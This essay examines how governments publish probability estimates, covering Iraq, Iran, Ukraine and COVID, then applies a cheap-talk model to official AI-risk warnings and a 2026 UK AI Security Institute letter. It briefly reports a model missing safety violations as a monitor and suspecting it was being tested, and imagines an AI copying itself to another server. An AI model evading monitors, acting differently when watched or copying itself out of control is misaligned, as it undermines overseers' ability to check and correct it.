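A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement. On 1 October 2002, while Congress was debating a war with Iraq, the agencies issued a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Three days later, the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified paper with much the same layout and conclusions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two texts.

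| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that" all key parts of the programme are active | All key parts of the programme are active |
| Chemical production | "We assess that" Baghdad has resumed it | Baghdad has resumed it |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
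| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies see compelling evidence of a nuclear purpose; the Department of Energy thinks the tubes are probably not part of the programme | Most specialists think the tubes are for enriching uranium, but "some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Probably for spreading biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably for spreading biological agents |
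| Biological attack on the United States | If the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could deliver agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

Much of the damage began with a decision to avoid the word "we". A committee of senior national security officials had asked for a public paper in May, months before Congress asked for the classified estimate. The intelligence officer in charge didn't know whether the paper would carry an agency's name, so he told the drafter to avoid "we" because readers might not know who it meant. Without "we judge that", a judgement about Iraq's germ weapons became a statement of fact. The officer told the Senate committee's staff that he had thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that the contents were judgements. But the staff found a 1998 paper on Iraq that used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt, with words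 such as "apparently" and "probably".

Officials left out the names of the dissenting agencies on purpose. They reasoned that if Iraq learned an American agency thought the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. The worry was sensible, but the omission kept readers from learning the most useful fact about the dispute, that the doubters knew the subject best. The Department of Energy had the government's nuclear experts, and Air Force intelligence was mainly responsible for analysing drones.

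The classified text was misleading on this point too. The "most agencies" that linked the tubes to nuclear weapons were four agencies, two of which mainly collect intelligence and don't analyse it from all sources. The four agencies that did such analysis were evenly split.

Congress authorised the use of force a week after the public paper came out. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a foreign policy think tank, called the estimate the "primary basis" for that decision. American forces invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, the White House approved the release of a fuller version of the estimate that July. The public could not compare the two texts until then, four months into the war that both had helped to justify.

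Better wording alone would not have fixed the estimate. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the Senate committee's finding that the main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. Even the classified summary stated flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", and a CIA analyst told the committee's staff that it should have read "we assess". A State Department analyst blamed the rush for the mismatch between the summary and the longer text, and noted that many people read only the summary. A faithful public version would therefore still have been wrong, though it would have given sceptical senators and voters more reason to ask questions.

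Some officials made claims that went beyond both texts. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* describes a later finding by the same committee that several of the administration's claims about Iraqi weapons had no basis in the intelligence of the time. Rules for how analysts write estimates can't prevent officials from making such claims, but a clear public estimate makes the claims easier to catch.

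### Iran: the doubts stayed in, and readers missed them

The agencies reformed their estimates after Iraq, and their November 2007 estimate on Iran was the showpiece of those reforms. The full estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes. The public text, *Iran* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2007), has a page explaining what words such as "probably" and "high confidence" mean, and it names the agencies that disagreed. This text was nearly identical to the classified summary. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a study published by the CIA, quotes the national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, comparing the changes to replacing "happy" with "glad".

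The summary opened with a judgement, made "with high confidence", that Tehran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in the autumn of 2003. A footnote defined the program as work on designing and building a weapon and any secret work on converting and enriching uranium, but not Iran's declared civil enrichment.

That exclusion changed the meaning of the headline finding. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Producing enough bomb material was the slow part of building a weapon, and the declared plant at Natanz was the main target of UN sanctions. The analysts still thought Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb sometime between 2010 and 2015. A reader who missed the footnote could easily conclude that the danger had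 receded, when the most worrying part of Iran's nuclear work was still going on.

The confidence levels were also uneven.

| Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iran was working on nuclear weapons until autumn 2003 | High |
| It halted the programme in autumn 2003 | High |
| The halt covered the entire weapons programme | Moderate, according to the Department of Energy and the council that drafted the estimate |
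| Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| At a minimum, Iran was keeping the option open | Moderate to high |

The Los Angeles Times reported the estimate under the headline *Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude*. The headline described the present, but the analysts were less sure about the present than about 2003. It also described Iran's ambitions, although the analysts had written that they didn't know whether Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons. The article itself did explain that obtaining weapons-grade material was the main obstacle to a bomb.

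The weapons programme was "on hold" only if Iran had halted it, the halt covered all of it, and Iran had not restarted it. Confidence levels are not probabilities and can't be multiplied, but an example with invented probabilities shows the problem. If the first claim had a 90 percent chance of being true, and the other two each had an 80 percent chance given the claims before them, the chance that all three were true would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58 percent. A headline that relied on all three would be much less certain than the sentence it was based on.

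Readers also had a reason to distrust the phrase "high confidence". In 2005 the agencies had used it for their judgement that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons". If the new estimate was right, Iran had halted its weapons work two years before that judgement.

### Why Washington published the Iran estimate

The analysts had not written the Iran summary for the public. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, had ruled in October that such summaries should stay classified, and the agency heads reaffirmed this when they approved the text on 27 November. The analysts led with the halt because it was the biggest change since 2005, and their new standards required them to draw attention to changes. They assumed their readers would be senior officials who knew why enrichment mattered.

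President George W. Bush overruled them that weekend, and the summary came out on Monday, 3 December. He and his vice president, Dick Cheney, expected the finding to leak and wanted to get the facts out first. Hadley pointed out that the 2005 judgement was already public, so members of Congress would compare the two and accuse the White House of hiding the new one. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the estimate, thought that because the United States had used its intelligence to persuade other countries to put pressure on Iran, it owed them an update when its view changed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), Congress had also required an unclassified summary by law.

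Hadley said that the text would have been "very different" if the analysts had written it for publication. He couldn't rewrite it when it reached him, because any difference between the secret and public versions would have looked like a repeat of Iraq. Because of the reform that protected the text from political editing, nobody could explain it to outsiders either.

### What the Iran estimate changed

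Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". Bush later wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. Yet the analysts had concluded that Iran stopped its weapons work mainly in response to international pressure, and they had meant the finding as evidence that diplomacy could work.

However, the estimate didn't end the sanctions campaign. The UN Security Council adopted a third round in March 2008 by 14 votes to none, with Indonesia abstaining, and a fourth in 2010. The disclosure may have delayed or weakened the third round, but Bush's account doesn't show by how much, and Russia and China had resisted tough sanctions even before the disclosure.

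Bush went further in his memoir, *Decision Points*, writing that the estimate had tied his hands on military action because he could not have explained attacking the nuclear sites of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme. An official estimate can evidently make a policy harder to defend in public even when it doesn't affect the main reason for the policy, in this case enrichment. But Bush was explaining his own inaction after leaving office, and nobody can know whether he would have ordered an attack without the estimate.

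The participants disagree about who was at fault. Fingar defended the work and complained that "spin and fantasy" had displaced serious discussion of it. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the UN, suspected that the authors had wanted to restrain the president, or else had been careless. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told similar critics that he had spent several afternoons making the authors prove their case. *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a critique from the conservative think tank Heritage Foundation, objected that the authors had buried an "extremely narrow" definition in a footnote.

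Treverton found Bolton's criticism "overheated but not wrong". He thought the summary should have opened with a warning that it was not about civil enrichment, and that it never clearly explained that the supply of bomb material determined how soon Iran could build a weapon. The evidence supports Treverton's criticism better than the charge of bias, since senior intelligence officials were still repeating the central finding in 2012. Unlike the Iraq estimate, which was wrong and made a war easier to justify, the Iran estimate held up as far as anyone could tell, but it still misled many people about the danger.

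### Ukraine: warnings meant for everyone

In late 2021 American officials had satellite images, intercepted messages and human sources indicating that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine, and they planned from the start to disclose intelligence about it. *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study (Jones, 2026), says that President Joe Biden hoped to deter the attack, unite the NATO allies and discredit any pretext that Russia might invent. A team from several agencies proposed what to release, and intelligence officers removed anything that could expose their sources.

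The White House tested disclosure on 3 December by giving the Washington Post a declassified document with a map and satellite photographs. It described Russian plans for an attack on several fronts with as many as 175,000 troops. Officials then disclosed more every week or two, often with details that anyone could check later. On 3 February, for example, they said that Russia planned to stage a fake video of a massacre, with actors as mourners. One person familiar with the strategy told Stars and Stripes (2022) that the main aim was to make people sceptical when such events occurred, not to make them believe every warning in advance.

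The likelihood of an invasion was harder to convey. According to The Intercept (2022), the CIA said in classified reports in December and January that Vladimir Putin had not yet decided to invade. Yet RFE/RL reported that in late January the White House spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, called an invasion "imminent". Two days later, Biden told Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that there was a "distinct possibility" of an invasion in February, a phrase much like the one that had misled the State Department in 1951. On 2 February Psaki dropped "imminent", explaining that it had wrongly suggested that Washington knew Putin had made up his mind.

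Accounts of what the US government knew don't fully agree. Jones writes that CIA director William Burns returned from Moscow in November believing that Putin had already decided to invade. Burns may have held a firmer view than his agency's analysts were willing to put in writing. The word "imminent" did not distinguish between an army that is ready to attack and a leader who has given the order.

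### How the allies took the warnings

At first, most of the large allies didn't believe the American warning. When Biden briefed four European leaders in October, only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. French and German officials thought Russia had too few troops to occupy Ukraine, and others thought it was bluffing. American officials rarely shared their raw evidence, and the 2002 public paper on Iraq still made allies doubt American intelligence nearly twenty years later.

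After a month of briefings, the allies all agreed to start planning in case the intelligence was right, even though they still disagreed about it. The Americans had only needed to convince them that war was likely enough to prepare for. This planning helped the allies respond quickly when Russia invaded. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, credits selected disclosures with helping to keep NATO together.

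The disclosures did not prevent the war, but Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, believed that exposing Russia's plans had at least delayed it. On 10 February the agencies expected an attack around the 16th or 17th. Russia attacked on the 24th, so any delay beyond the forecast dates was about a week, which problems in the Russian army could explain just as well.

### Zelensky's objection

The government of Ukraine, the country in danger, objected most strongly to the warnings. On 20 January, Zelensky asked people to stop running to the banks and stocking up on food, according to bne IntelliNews' *Zelenskiy plays down war fears as tensions continue to rise*. Eight days later, he told foreign journalists that the panic "cost Ukrainians dearly", DW (2022) reported. The government was spending its foreign reserves to support the currency, and the Kyiv Post reported that Zelensky wanted another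 $4.5 billion to calm the economy.

Despite his public calm, he did not ignore the threat. OSW's *The power of keeping calm* (2022), a commentary from a Polish research institute, noted that Kyiv was also asking the West for weapons and severe sanctions. According to Arab News' *US intel predicted Russia's invasion plans. Did it matter?*, a Ukrainian official later said that the government had been convinced about two weeks before the invasion that it was coming, but had played down the threat to limit panic and economic damage. Kyiv's public statements therefore understated its private estimate, while Washington appears to have overstated the CIA's by calling an invasion "imminent".

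Zelensky defended this choice in August 2022 in the Washington Post's *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky*. He said that if he had told people to save money and store food, Ukraine would have lost $7 billion a month from October, people would have fled, and Russia would have conquered the country in three days. Those losses would have totaled about $35 billion from October to February. But he appears to have taken the monthly figure from the losses after the full invasion began, which he put at $5 billion to $7 billion a month. If so, his argument assumes that a warning would have hurt the economy as much as the war itself.

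Many Ukrainians reacted angrily to the interview. Stars and Stripes (2022) described people who said they would have made different choices if they had known what was coming, and critics who partly blamed Zelensky for the atrocities that followed. Zelensky did not call up reservists until the day before the attack. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought an earlier call-up would not have stopped the invasion but might have allowed "a bit of a better fight".

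Zelensky also made a stronger complaint, that the warnings came in "general phrases" and that he didn't get the weapons he needed when he asked for them. Burns did give him some specifics in January, including a Russian plan to seize Hostomel airport near Kyiv, which Russian troops attacked on the first day of the invasion. But a more precise warning would not have given Ukraine the artillery it lacked. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner conclude in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* that intelligence gives a side a significant advantage only if the people who receive it see value in it and use it.

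### The public forecast

American officials never published a percentage for the invasion of Ukraine, but the public could follow one on Metaculus. According to Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict*, the combined forecast had reached 52 percent by 18 January. It fell to 45 percent by 28 January, the day Zelensky told journalists that the situation was no more tense than before, and rose again in February. Nobody has shown that Zelensky caused the dip, but forecasters who heard "imminent" from Washington and "don't panic" from Kyiv could reasonably have settled near even odds.

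The forecasters had read the official disclosures, so their forecasts were not an independent check on the government, and both could have been wrong together. But the forecasters could revise their figure a few points at a time, whereas officials who had said "imminent" could only repeat the word or withdraw it.

### COVID-19: "low confidence" becomes a verdict

American intelligence agencies have described the origin of COVID-19 in terms of probability, even though it is a past event, because they lack decisive evidence. In May 2021 Biden gave them 90 days to investigate whether the virus had passed to people from an animal or through a laboratory accident in Wuhan. ODNI published a summary of their findings that August, and in 2023 Congress passed a law requiring it to declassify more. The full assessments remain classified, so outsiders can't compare them with the public wording line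 by line.

| Date | Natural origin most likely | Laboratory-associated origin most likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, low confidence | FBI, moderate confidence | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the council | FBI and Department of Energy | CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025, after the CIA's change | Four agencies and the council | FBI, Department of Energy and CIA | One agency |

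The Department of Energy's change became public through a leak in February 2023, when the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Lab Leak Most Likely Origin of Covid-19 Pandemic, Energy Department Now Says". The article reported that the department had only "low confidence" in this judgement, but the headline left this out, and many people saw only the headline. More agencies still leaned towards a natural origin than towards a lab leak.

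The CIA announced its own change of assessment in January 2025, two days after a new director took office. It had "low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one, and said both remained plausible. Officials said analysts had reconsidered existing evidence rather than obtained new intelligence. An agency can go from undecided to a low-confidence judgment without learning much, so the change was less important than the coverage implied.

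People who shortened the CIA's judgement to "the CIA believes it was a lab leak" left out two separate doubts. The CIA gave no probability, and "more likely" could mean only 51 percent. "Low confidence" meant that even this judgement might change.

Beijing rejected the assessments whatever their wording. In 2021, China's embassy in Washington called the report unscientific, even though most of the agencies that had reached a view favoured a natural origin. After the Energy Department's assessment leaked, a foreign ministry spokeswoman told the Americans to stop smearing China. In 2025 she responded to the CIA's assessment by citing a joint study by China and the World Health Organization that had called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". In April 2025 the White House published a web page that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin. Later that month China published an official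 paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared in the United States first.

The quarrel began before the estimates were published. In July 2021, a month before ODNI released its summary, China rejected the World Health Organization's plan for a second study, partly because the plan included laboratory accidents. The summary's careful wording did not soften China's response, probably because Beijing objected to American intelligence agencies investigating the question at all and, as the accused, had little reason to care whether their confidence was low or moderate.

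### Where the caveat was, and what the words covered

All four disclosures reached the public with some of their uncertainty missing. Officials deleted the caveats from the Iraq paper. The Iran summary had them in a footnote and in the lines below the opening sentence. The CIA's statement on COVID-19 had "low confidence" in the same sentence as the judgement, and people still left it out. Putting the caveat closer to the claim makes it easier to write an honest article, but headlines may still omit it.

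The definitions caused more lasting trouble, because even someone who remembered every caveat could misunderstand what the estimate covered. "Lab leak" suggests an engineered virus escaping from a lab. The agencies' category was much wider, and in 2021 it included researchers catching a natural virus while collecting samples. A person could therefore accept a "laboratory-associated" origin and still believe that the virus came from nature. Most agencies thought, with low confidence, that nobody had engineered it.

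People disagreed about what counted as an "invasion" of Ukraine. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and backed separatists in the east since then, so many Ukrainians thought the war had already lasted eight years. When Biden suggested in January 2022 that the West might respond differently to a "minor incursion", Zelensky answered that there were no minor incursions. A probability of "invasion" that didn't specify the scale of the attack could have covered anything from a border raid to an assault on Kyiv.

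The term "loss of control" could cause the same confusion. Officials might use it for an AI system that copies itself to another company's server for an afternoon, while the public might picture one that nobody could ever switch off.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Four cases are too few to show how often disclosure goes wrong, and these are famous because the stakes were high or the estimates caused trouble. The Iran finding illustrates this bias, because intelligence chiefs repeated its substance in public testimony in 2011 and 2012 without comparable controversy. In 2007, the finding had contradicted what they said two years earlier, and it was published during a debate about war. Surprise seems to have mattered at least as much as wording, so an institute that published estimates regularly might get calmer reactions than one that published only rarely.

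The cases also influenced one another. The analysts who wrote the Iran estimate were trying to avoid the mistakes made over Iraq, and European officials doubted the warnings about Ukraine partly because of Iraq. This makes the four cases more like a single history of American intelligence's reputation than four separate experiments. A new AI institute would be less burdened by this history, but it would also have less of a track record to earn trust.

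Estimates that governments don't publish can still leak. Bush expected the Iran finding to leak, and the Energy Department's view on COVID-19 did leak, without an official text that readers could check it against. Sometimes, then, we should compare a document that officials have prepared for the public with a leak to a reporter, and disclosure then looks better than the uproar over Iran suggests.

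All four estimates also concerned what another state had done or might do, usually in secret. An AI institute would often judge companies in its own country, whose systems it may be able to test and whose conduct its government can regulate. It would need to protect trade secrets, but would have fewer spies to protect. The cases are most relevant to estimates of AI misuse by foreign states, where officials would face the same pressure to hide their sources and the same denials from abroad.

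The four estimates also differed in how soon people could check them. Russia's invasion settled the argument about Ukraine within three months of the first public disclosure. The argument about Iraq's weapons was settled only after a war, when a search was made for them. Years after the pandemic began, the agencies still disagreed about its origin, and people could judge their estimates only by the quality of the reasoning or by how much they trusted the source. People would probably have to judge an estimate of AI catastrophe in the same way for decades.

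## What does an official AI warning signal to other governments?

A foreign government that receives an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe has to judge the source, because it can't wait decades to find out whether the estimate was right. Its officials will want to know what the publisher gains by being believed.

Over one weekend in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called on AI companies to slow down work on the most advanced systems. That Monday, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" served no one's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). On Tuesday, when a journalist asked how China assessed the risks, Guo said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", as Xinhua's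 *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported.

Guo objected to a warning from American executives, evidently without disputing the danger. One of those executives, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten US national security. In the state-run Global Times, Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. An official who shares that view can accept everything an American says about the risk and still reject the remedy.

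A signal is a statement or act from which others infer what the sender knows, wants or will do, and an official estimate of AI risk carries all three kinds of information. If Britain calls loss of control over AI likely, other governments learn something about what British testers have found, but they also infer that Britain wants new rules and may soon write some. Motives are the easiest of the three to investigate, because a foreign ministry can ask its diplomats and study the sender's budgets and past speeches, whereas few governments can test the leading American models themselves.

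### How much can an interested party communicate?

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how far a listener should discount such a statement in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They modelled cheap talk, meaning statements that the sender loses nothing by making, so the listener must judge the sender's motives. Only the sender knows the truth. The listener wants to believe the truth, but the sender wants the listener to believe something slightly different, and that difference is the sender's bias.

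Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An institute knows the figure and wants a foreign government to believe it is 0.05 higher. Both sides know about this bias.

Exact figures soon become useless. If the government believed the published figure, an institute that knew the true probability was 0.30 would publish 0.35. A government that expected this would subtract 0.05. The institute would then publish 0.40, the government would subtract 0.10, and they would never settle on a figure that both could rely on.

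Broad categories can remain credible because an institute can exaggerate only by reporting a higher category, which may raise the government's estimate of the risk more than the institute wants. With a bias of 0.05, at most three categories are credible.

| Message | The truth lies between | Government's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

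The borders between categories fall where the institute does equally well with either neighboring message. When the true value is 0.133, the institute wants the government to believe 0.183. "Low" would lead the government to believe 0.067 and "middle" would lead it to believe 0.300, so both miss by about 0.117. "Low" comes closer to the institute's target if the true value is slightly lower, and "middle" does if it is slightly higher. The same holds at the upper border, 0.467, where the messages on either side both miss by 0.217. The institute therefore picks the honest category without being forced to.

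Each category has to be 0.2 wider than the one below it, which is four times the bias. A fourth category can't fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other three would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6, or 1.2, and only 1 is available. With a bias of 0.25, the second category would have to be 1 wider than the first, so only one category fits. The government then learns nothing from the institute and should ignore it.

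| Bias | Most categories that can be credible |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

These are upper limits, because in the model it is always possible that the government ignores every message and the institute, knowing this, doesn't bother to choose its messages carefully.

### Coarse words and exact percentages

If Britain published a figure of 62 percent and everyone knew it had a bias of five percentage points, a reader in Washington would learn only that the true figure was in the model's top category. The extra precision would not help a foreign government, though it could help a reader who trusts the source. Even the seven terms on the British, American and IPCC scales may be too many. In the model, seven categories are credible only when the bias is below about 1.2 percentage points, and a government in the middle of a diplomatic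 campaign probably has a larger bias than that.

This is a weak argument for using words, because the model gives no reason to think a vague word is more honest than a percentage. It implies only that switching from words to numbers won't by itself make a distrusted government's warnings more informative.

The categories are also narrow at the low end and wide at the high end, because the institute wants to push beliefs upwards. A publisher known to favour alarm is therefore most informative when it reassures. For a publisher that wants the risk to look small, the categories are reversed: 0 to 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87, and 0.87 to 1. A government that wants its companies to build AI as fast as possible would be most informative when it said the danger was very high. The 2007 estimate on Iran was somewhat similar, since it undercut the policy of the president who released it.

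Bias also hurts the sender. In the three-category example, the government's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing. The average squared distance between the government's belief and the one the institute wants it to hold is about 0.018. This would fall to 0.0025 if the institute could commit to publishing the exact truth and the government knew it had done so. The institute would therefore do better by provably giving up the attempt to tilt foreign opinion, which is a practical argument for keeping forecasters away from ministers who need a particular answer.

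### Where the model fits badly

An even spread between 0 and 1 poorly describes what experts believe about the worst outcomes. Most of the LEAP panel's median estimates for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity are below 10 percent. If both sides considered every probability between 0 and 10 percent equally likely, a bias of only 2.5 percentage points would make every message uninformative. With a bias of half a point, messages could distinguish three ranges, divided at about 1.3 and 4.7 percent.

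In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender knows the truth and the receiver knows the size of the sender's bias. But no institute knows the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a foreign government has to guess how biased the institute is. In Britain's case, even the direction of the bias is unclear, because AISI gets its money from ministers who may want a strong warning, while its access to new models depends partly on companies that may not want one.

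The model also assumes one listener and one conversation. A British warning reaches voters, investors, AI companies and the US and Chinese governments at once, and an exaggeration that helps with one audience may do harm with another. An institute that expects to publish for years also has a reputation to protect, which should make it less likely to exaggerate than the model implies.

Finally, others can check some of what an institute publishes. If it reports that a model broke its rules in a fifth of tests, the model's developer can contest the result and another institute can repeat the tests. Such evidence can be credible even from a heavily biased institute, although the institute still chooses which tests to report.

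### The letter of 29 November

The AI Security Institute's letter to Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July, contains both kinds of material. Institute directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed it, gave as their main judgement that AI "could" outpace people's capacity to supervise and control it if development continues "on the current course", and that serious harm might follow. They described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this.

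That judgement includes neither a percentage nor a term from the probability yardstick, and the news reports on the letter don't quote either from elsewhere in it. De Zoete and Burnikell expressed their uncertainty in ordinary words. "Could" applies to anything with a probability above zero. "Highly uncertain" resembles a rating of low confidence, but they didn't use the official ratings. "On the current course" makes the judgement a conditional forecast, but they didn't say which policies would count as a change of course. They also gave no date and no test for deciding when capabilities have outrun control. One careful reader might take the sentence to mean 10 percent and another 60 percent.

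They were much less hesitant about the state of the science. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and reports their view that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes their view that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months".

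The evidence behind these statements varies in how easily a foreign government could check it:

| Evidence in the letter | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| The length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months, then in under five by February, and faster since | Any institute with access to the models |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19 percent of the transcripts it reviewed | OpenAI, or another institute given the transcripts |
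| The same model suspected it was being examined in 85 percent of runs | The same |
| AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February | Anthropic only |
| OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares | OpenAI only |

The first row comes from Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and the rest from Faisal, who notes that nobody has independently audited the two companies' figures. In those two rows, the signals come from the companies, which have their own biases. A company raising money may want investors to think its AI does a lot of research, and one facing regulation may want officials to think it does less.

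### A warning with a proposal attached

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, and on 30 November his office posted it along with a press release. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four "guardrails" for other countries to adopt: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public and be kept from bad actors. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails.

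A sceptical foreign official would notice that Britain stands to benefit from the compact, which would make independent testing normal, because AISI is among the few bodies able to do it. Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and promised that it would publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The recent Budget had also put another £500 million into a package that includes testing advanced AI.

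The order of events looks awkward too. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September that Burnham already planned to use the presidency to negotiate an agreement, presenting Britain as an honest broker, so the letter can't have prompted the plan. Perhaps Downing Street wanted evidence for a policy it had already chosen. AISI's earlier findings may equally have persuaded Burnham that the policy was needed, in which case the letter put on record what he had already been told. The dates fit both explanations, and a government that dislikes the plan will assume that the policy came before the evidence.

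Burnham included the words "highly uncertain" when he read the main judgement to a parliamentary committee. In his prepared quotation for the press release, he left them out and said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". ABC News went further in its headline, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham also linked the letter to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed AI had assisted. The attack gave the announcement urgency, but it is weak evidence about AI escaping human control because it was a case of misuse and was still under investigation.

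### How Washington, Beijing and the companies responded

News reports up to 5 December mentioned no formal answer from Washington or Beijing to the letter. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, described American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles to Burnham's plan. Both governments had made their positions fairly clear in the autumn, before AISI began writing the letter.

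The American position was discouraging. A White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) found the administration divided at home but still keen for other countries to follow its lead. President Donald Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a phrase that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. In late September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed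 accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The US government can also delay AISI's warnings by delaying the tests they are based on. The White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. AISI has evidently kept some access, since it reported on GPT-6.2 Astra two months later.

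*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an essay listing six risks from AI, including a threat to the regime itself, while Beijing rejected calls to slow down. An analyst quoted in *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Guo insisted that the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules, which fits poorly with a compact negotiated in the G20 under a British chair. On 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao was answering the American companies, not AISI.

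Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI next. Downing Street described what he asked them but not their answers. The three executives may well agree with AISI about the risk, since Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September, but letting AISI check their work on terms set by governments would be a larger concession.

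### Acts that cost something

Governments can also reveal their beliefs by taking actions that require a sacrifice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any such system.

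Outsiders can learn more from a costly government order than from a letter warning that a disaster "could" happen, because the order implies a minimum probability and the word "could" does not. Suppose, with invented figures, that an order costs the country $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $50 billion. A government that weighs only those two sums would issue the order only if it put the chance of the disaster above 1 in 50, or 2 percent.

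The minimum probability implied by the order is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The immediate losses fell on Anthropic and its customers, so the officials who signed the order may have seen little downside to it. They may also have wanted leverage over the company, and any such added benefit lowers the probability needed to justify the order. Export controls also keep technology from foreigners, while an official worried about loss of control would be as worried about a model in the United States as about the same model abroad. Other governments could reasonably conclude that Washington feared misuse by foreigners or wanted to guard an advantage, and neither conclusion would bring them closer to a safety agreement.

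Britain's £500 million also covers AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, which suggests that the government is sincerely worried about cyberattacks. The spending is weaker evidence that ministers believe what AISI wrote about oversight. If Britain restricted its own companies or delayed a profitable data centre because of that judgement, foreign governments would have better reason to think it meant what it published.

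### Testing a rival's models

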